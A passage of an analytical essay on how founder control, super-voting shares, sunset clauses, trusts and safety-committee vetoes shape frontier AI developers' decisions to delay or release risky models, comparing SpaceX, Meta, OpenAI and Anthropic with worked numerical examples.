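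Some of the danger was to the developers themselves. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with Critical hacking ability could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. A company that stops training to secure its own network is protecting its property as well as the public.

OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, and it let officials examine the model before release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that the government's framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. Altman stressed that OpenAI did not have to take part, but a company that wants government contracts and favourable laws has good reasons to cooperate.

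One delay is weak evidence about a controller even without these other causes. Suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to be careful or careless. She gives a careful founder a 60% chance of announcing a delay in a given year, and a careless one a 30% chance. If the founder announces a delay, the chance that he is careful rises from 50% to 67%. If a scandal would have pushed either kind of founder into a delay, the chance stays at 50%.

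Companies also choose what to disclose. Suppose two developers each have serious doubts about ten models, delay two and release the other eight. If only one announces its delays, it will look much more careful. Neither is likely to publicise its doubts about the eight it released. OpenAI's record may look better than Meta's or xAI's partly because OpenAI explained its pauses at length.

### Which claims survive

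Frontier developers sometimes accept commercial disadvantages for safety. Anthropic kept two restrictions that the Pentagon wanted it to drop, and OpenAI delayed Astra and withheld its successor. Even if the companies had mixed motives, these cases are evidence against the view that commercial pressure makes all restraint impossible.

Founders do not need super-voting shares to show this much restraint. Altman has none, and Anthropic's founders had none when they refused the Pentagon. It is also too strong to say that such control makes founders reckless. Meta's record on children and xAI's handling of Grok count against their founders, but Google's two founders have left daily management to others, and Zuckerberg's delay of a Muse model may have been a real sacrifice. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of the shares from the effect of their holders' character.

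Defenders of founder control can still argue that it matters in a dispute where waiting would cost shareholders $100 billion, even if nobody needs 50.1% of the votes to survive a two-week pause. No developer is known to have accepted a loss on that scale for safety, with or without protection from investors. Anthropic's founders now have the votes for such a dispute. Outsiders would learn much from their conduct only if Anthropic held back a model long enough for its investors to want new directors, while its rivals kept selling theirs.

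## Terms that limit concentrated control

As Adams and Ferreira point out, an arrangement that protects founders with good judgement also protects those with bad judgement, so a company needs some way to replace a controller who turns out to be wrong. A developer can give a founder extra votes but limit which decisions they cover, how long they last and whose consent she needs.

### The dispute over a fixed date

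In October 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq to require a time limit on unequal voting rights at newly listed companies. *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions* (Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every share carry one vote no later than seven years after the listing. Shareholders could extend the founders' extra votes for up to seven years at a time, but only if a majority of each share class agreed, so the founders could not extend them alone.

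The Council chose seven years because studies suggested that unequal votes start to do harm between five and nine years after a listing. It argued that a founder's skills become dated and that investors can't foresee a company's circumstances many years ahead. A date is also simple to apply, because nobody has to prove that the founder did anything wrong. The Council had counted 25 American companies that listed with such limits from 2004 onwards, and four had already moved smoothly to equal votes.

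The exchanges did not adopt the rule. In 2019 the Council asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to seek the power to impose a similar one, according to IR Impact's *CII ramps up pursuit of dual-class sunsets* (2019). *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019), a letter published by the free-market think tank R Street, called a mandatory limit "extremely unwise". SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in 2026 with no time limit.

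*The Problem of Sunsets*, by the law professors Fisch and Solomon (2019), makes the fullest case against ending a founder's control on a fixed date. It argues that the number of years elapsed is a poor guide to when that control stops being useful. A bad founder can ruin a company in two years, while a good one may need fifteen to bring a drug to market. The software company Workday chose a 20-year limit when its founders were 71 and 46, so the older would be 91 when it took effect. The paper takes no position on whether unequal votes are good for companies.

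As a known end date approaches, it can also lead a founder to take excessive risks, move opportunities to her other companies or sell her control at a high price while she still has it.

Fisch and Solomon don't think a vote on renewal solves these problems. Ordinary shareholders gain control if they refuse to renew, so they have a reason to end even an arrangement that works. And if they couldn't judge the founder's plans when the company listed, they may be no better at judging her next plans. The second point seems too strong, because shareholders would learn a good deal about her honesty and competence from seven years of results.

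Companies can also postpone the date when special votes expire. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, extended its founder's special votes, and a Delaware court upheld the extension because independent directors and the other shareholders had approved it.

### Why seven years may be both too long and too short

Under the Council's rule, Musk's extra votes at SpaceX would last until June 2033 and those of Anthropic's founders until November 2033. If AI advances as quickly as the developers expect, they will make many of their most important decisions before the extra votes expire.

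Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of facing its most dangerous decision within three years of listing, a 30% chance of facing it in the next four years and a 10% chance of facing it later. With a seven-year limit on super-voting control, the founder has a 90% chance of still being in control when the decision comes. A three-year limit reduces that to 60% and leaves a 40% chance that investors are in control. Changing the limit doesn't help someone who trusts neither the founder nor the investors, because it only shifts control between them.

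A renewal vote could make matters worse. A founder who had held back profitable models would probably have lower returns to show investors than one who had released everything, so she would be less likely to win another seven years. That would give a founder who wanted to win the vote a reason to release a doubtful model in year six.

At most companies, control passes to ordinary shareholders when the founder's super-voting rights expire, but at Anthropic the trust would still elect most of the directors. A developer with a similar trust could set an early expiry date for those rights without handing the company to investors at a dangerous moment, although it would depend more on the trustees.

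A developer could instead end the founder's special votes when one of its models reaches a stated level of danger. This would fit the technology better than a fixed date. But the developer's own staff usually run the tests, and the founder would have a reason to hope they found nothing, so an outside evaluator would have to decide when a model had reached that level.

### When the founder sells, dies or leaves

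Fisch and Solomon think it makes more sense to end super-voting rights when an event weakens the case for them, though they would not make such terms compulsory. They cite Andrew Winden's study of 139 dual-class companies, 48 of which had a sunset based on the founders' ownership. Just over half of the 48 set the threshold at 10%. The review site Yelp moved to equal votes in 2016, after its founders' stake fell below 10%, and its shares rose 2.6%.

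An ownership threshold lets a founder keep control only while she owns a minimum share of the company. This addresses the danger that a founder with a small stake will disregard other shareholders' losses. But if her shares carry ten votes each, a 10% threshold does little, because she would lose her majority of the votes at 9.1% without it. The same threshold would have done more at the games company Zynga, whose founder had 70 votes a share and could have kept control with less than 3% of the equity.

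Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) warn in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* that Musk could sell any part of his stake without loosening his control. An ownership threshold below which he would lose control would prevent that. At Anthropic, however, a threshold could discourage the founders from giving away their equity. If the seven founders kept their pledge to give away 80% of it, their combined stake would fall from about 12.6% to 2.5%. A 10% threshold would therefore make them choose between keeping the pledge and keeping control. Those who chose control would hold more equity and so have more to lose from delaying a model. They would also have a reason to avoid selling new shares to pay for computing, since that would dilute their stake.

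A founder's extra votes could also end at death, which is easier to define than a small stake, but many companies let founders leave those votes to their heirs. As of 2019, Zuckerberg could do so at Facebook, now Meta. The company had proposed to end this right as part of a plan to issue non-voting shares, but it dropped the plan when shareholders sued. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect control of SpaceX to pass to Musk's heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name.

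Illness causes more trouble. At 95, Sumner Redstone still controlled the media companies CBS and Viacom, though he reportedly could no longer speak coherently, and his daughter fought both boards over who could use his votes. The ride-hailing company Lyft ends a founder's special voting rights if a doctor finds that he cannot do any substantial paid work because of a condition likely to kill him within a year or last at least a year. A founder could be too ill to follow a safety review and still fall well short of that standard.

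A company can also end the special votes when the founder stops running it. Such a term would have ended Page and Brin's control of Alphabet in 2019. It could also make a dismissal final, since a founder who lost her extra votes along with her job could not use them to elect friendlier directors. To avoid losing those votes, she might replace the directors at the first sign of trouble, or keep her title for decades while doing little work. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that SpaceX does not require Musk to spend any set amount of time there.

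### Votes that cover only some decisions

A company could let a founder's extra votes count only when someone tries to buy it or change its mission. The news agency Reuters has had a similar arrangement since 1984. Its trustees hold a special share that lets them outvote everyone else if a buyer threatens the agency's independence, but gives them no say over ordinary business. They can also choose not to use the share, as in 2008, when they let the Thomson family take majority control.

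Such votes would stop a hostile bidder from buying a cautious developer in order to release its model, but dissatisfied investors could still elect new directors who would release it. A developer could close this gap by letting the founder use her extra votes to keep directors in office but not to remove them. She could then protect a board that delayed a model, but could not dismiss one that overruled her. However, she could also protect a reckless board that agreed with her, so it would matter a great deal who originally chose the directors.

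Votes on changes of mission cover less than they seem to, because a company can change its policies without changing its mission. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it changed a company policy but not its stated purpose, so a vote limited to the mission in the charter would not have applied.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times. The newspaper's controlling family elects about 70% of its directors, and public shareholders elect the rest. This gives public shareholders a voice on the board and access to its information, but not enough votes to control its decisions.

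### Removing a controller for misconduct

Fisch and Solomon briefly suggest ending a founder's super-voting rights if she commits misconduct, such as breaching her duties to the company. An AI developer could list more specific grounds in its charter, including hiding test results from the board, releasing a model that a safety committee has blocked or using an unreleased model for private purposes.

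Someone would still have to prove the misconduct, and the company could release several models before a court ruled. The company could suspend the founder's votes while an arbitrator heard the case, but then investors who wanted a faster release could accuse a cautious founder simply to suspend her votes. The term also would not apply to a founder who sincerely believed that a dangerous model was safe, because that mistake is not on the list of misconduct.

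A founder with most of the votes may also try to remove the limits on their power. The insurance group Delphi Financial had promised all shareholders the same price in a merger, and the promise was in its charter. Its founder tried to use his votes to delete it, and in 2012 a Delaware judge concluded that his conduct was coercive. A limit is safer if changing it requires the consent of someone the founder does not control.

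### Approval from a second body

A safety committee with a veto, like OpenAI's, can stop a release without taking over the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can also stop company decisions, though perhaps only through the directors it elects.

How well a committee can check executives depends largely on who has to act first, as it does with a regulator. If the committee must object in time to stop a decision, executives have little reason to inform it. They have more reason to do so if they need its written approval.

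A veto also does little to constrain a founder who can replace the committee's members, as Musk could at SpaceX. Committee members would be more secure if they had fixed terms and an outside body chose their successors.

### Who chooses the trustees

Because Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, a shared blind spot could last for years. Outside bodies could instead nominate some of the trustees. For example, a scientific academy, a court and a consumer organisation could each nominate one of five trustees, and the existing trustees could choose the other two. Neither the company nor any single outsider would choose a majority. Reuters has used a method like this, and judges from the European Court of Human Rights have served on the committee that nominates its trustees.

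Independent selection makes it harder for a founder to pick her own supervisors, but outside nominators may know little about AI, and companies and governments would have a reason to lobby them. The nominators could also choose someone who thinks the developer is too cautious.

### Publishing the reasons for overruling safety advice

A developer could also promise to explain its reasons whenever its leaders reject the advice of its safety staff. Investors already ask companies for similar explanations. In its letter to SpaceX, CII said that a company should rarely let one person be both chairman and chief executive, and that if it does, it should explain in writing why this is good for shareholders.

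This would help because outsiders hear about the models a company delays but seldom about the doubts it sets aside. Regulators and shareholders could compare the reasons given with what happened later. People would no longer have to guess whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever asked for a delay.

But an explanation doesn't stop a release. Executives may publish vague statements written by lawyers, or pressure staff to soften their advice so that there is nothing to overrule. Publishing some details would also help attackers, so a company could give the full reasons to a regulator immediately and publish a shorter version within, say, 30 days.

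### How four developers compare

| Company | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can remove the controller | What ends the control | Who outside can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk, through his Class B votes | Nobody | No date; Class B holders elect most directors while any Class B share exists | Regulators; investors with 3% of the shares can sue |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Nobody | No date; his votes would have to fall below half | Regulators and courts |
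| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The Foundation's own directors, unless a court intervenes | The Foundation's consent, after notice to California's attorney general | Regulators; the attorney general can enforce the 2025 agreement |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Founders and employees could together overrule the trust, on thezvi's reading; nobody outside can take away the founders' share | The founders' share ends about 18 months after fewer than three remain; the trust has no end date | Regulators; investors with $2 million of stock can sue |

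None of the four has a fixed end date. Only OpenAI gives a public official a specific role in changes to its control structure. Zuckerberg's control of Meta may be less settled than it looks, since, according to The Legal 500, a lawsuit filed in Delaware in autumn 2026 challenged a recapitalisation meant to preserve it.

### One disputed release under four sets of terms

Suppose a founder owns 5% of a developer and has 51% of the votes. She wants to release a system that would add $40 billion to the company's value. The safety committee thinks the release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $200 billion and other people $1 trillion.

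On those figures, the company can expect to gain $20 billion from the release, after allowing for the accident, and the founder's share of that is $1 billion. Other people can expect to lose $100 billion.

If nothing limits her control, the system is released. The committee can advise against it and the directors can agree, but she can replace the directors, and can do so within days if the charter allows shareholders to act in writing without a meeting. Most directors would probably give in before she had to replace them.

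A seven-year sunset makes no difference if the dispute comes in year four. In the last months of year seven, it gives her a reason to hurry the release. If the dispute comes in year eight, her share of the votes has fallen to 5% and the other shareholders can choose directors who will listen to the committee. But those shareholders expect to gain $19 billion from the release, so they may want it as much as she does. A fund that owned the same fraction of every listed company would oppose the release only if more than a fifth of the outside harm fell on other companies in its portfolio.

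A committee veto stops a controlling shareholder from releasing an AI system if she cannot replace the members or change the charter without their consent. She could still use the system inside the company or train a more powerful one, unless the veto also covers those decisions.

Now suppose an independent body elects four of the seven directors, and her votes elect the other three. If the four agree with the committee, they can forbid the release and restrict internal use. They can dismiss her as chief executive if she disobeys, and she cannot use her 51% to remove them. But the body has to hear about the dispute in time, and its directors have to believe the committee rather than the founder. A veto could hold the system back while they decided.

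If the founder were the cautious one, the same terms would have different effects. Under the first arrangement, her votes would let her delay the system's release. Once a sunset had taken effect, investors could overrule her. The independent body's directors could dismiss her and release the system. The committee could not force her to release it, because its veto only lets it block a release.
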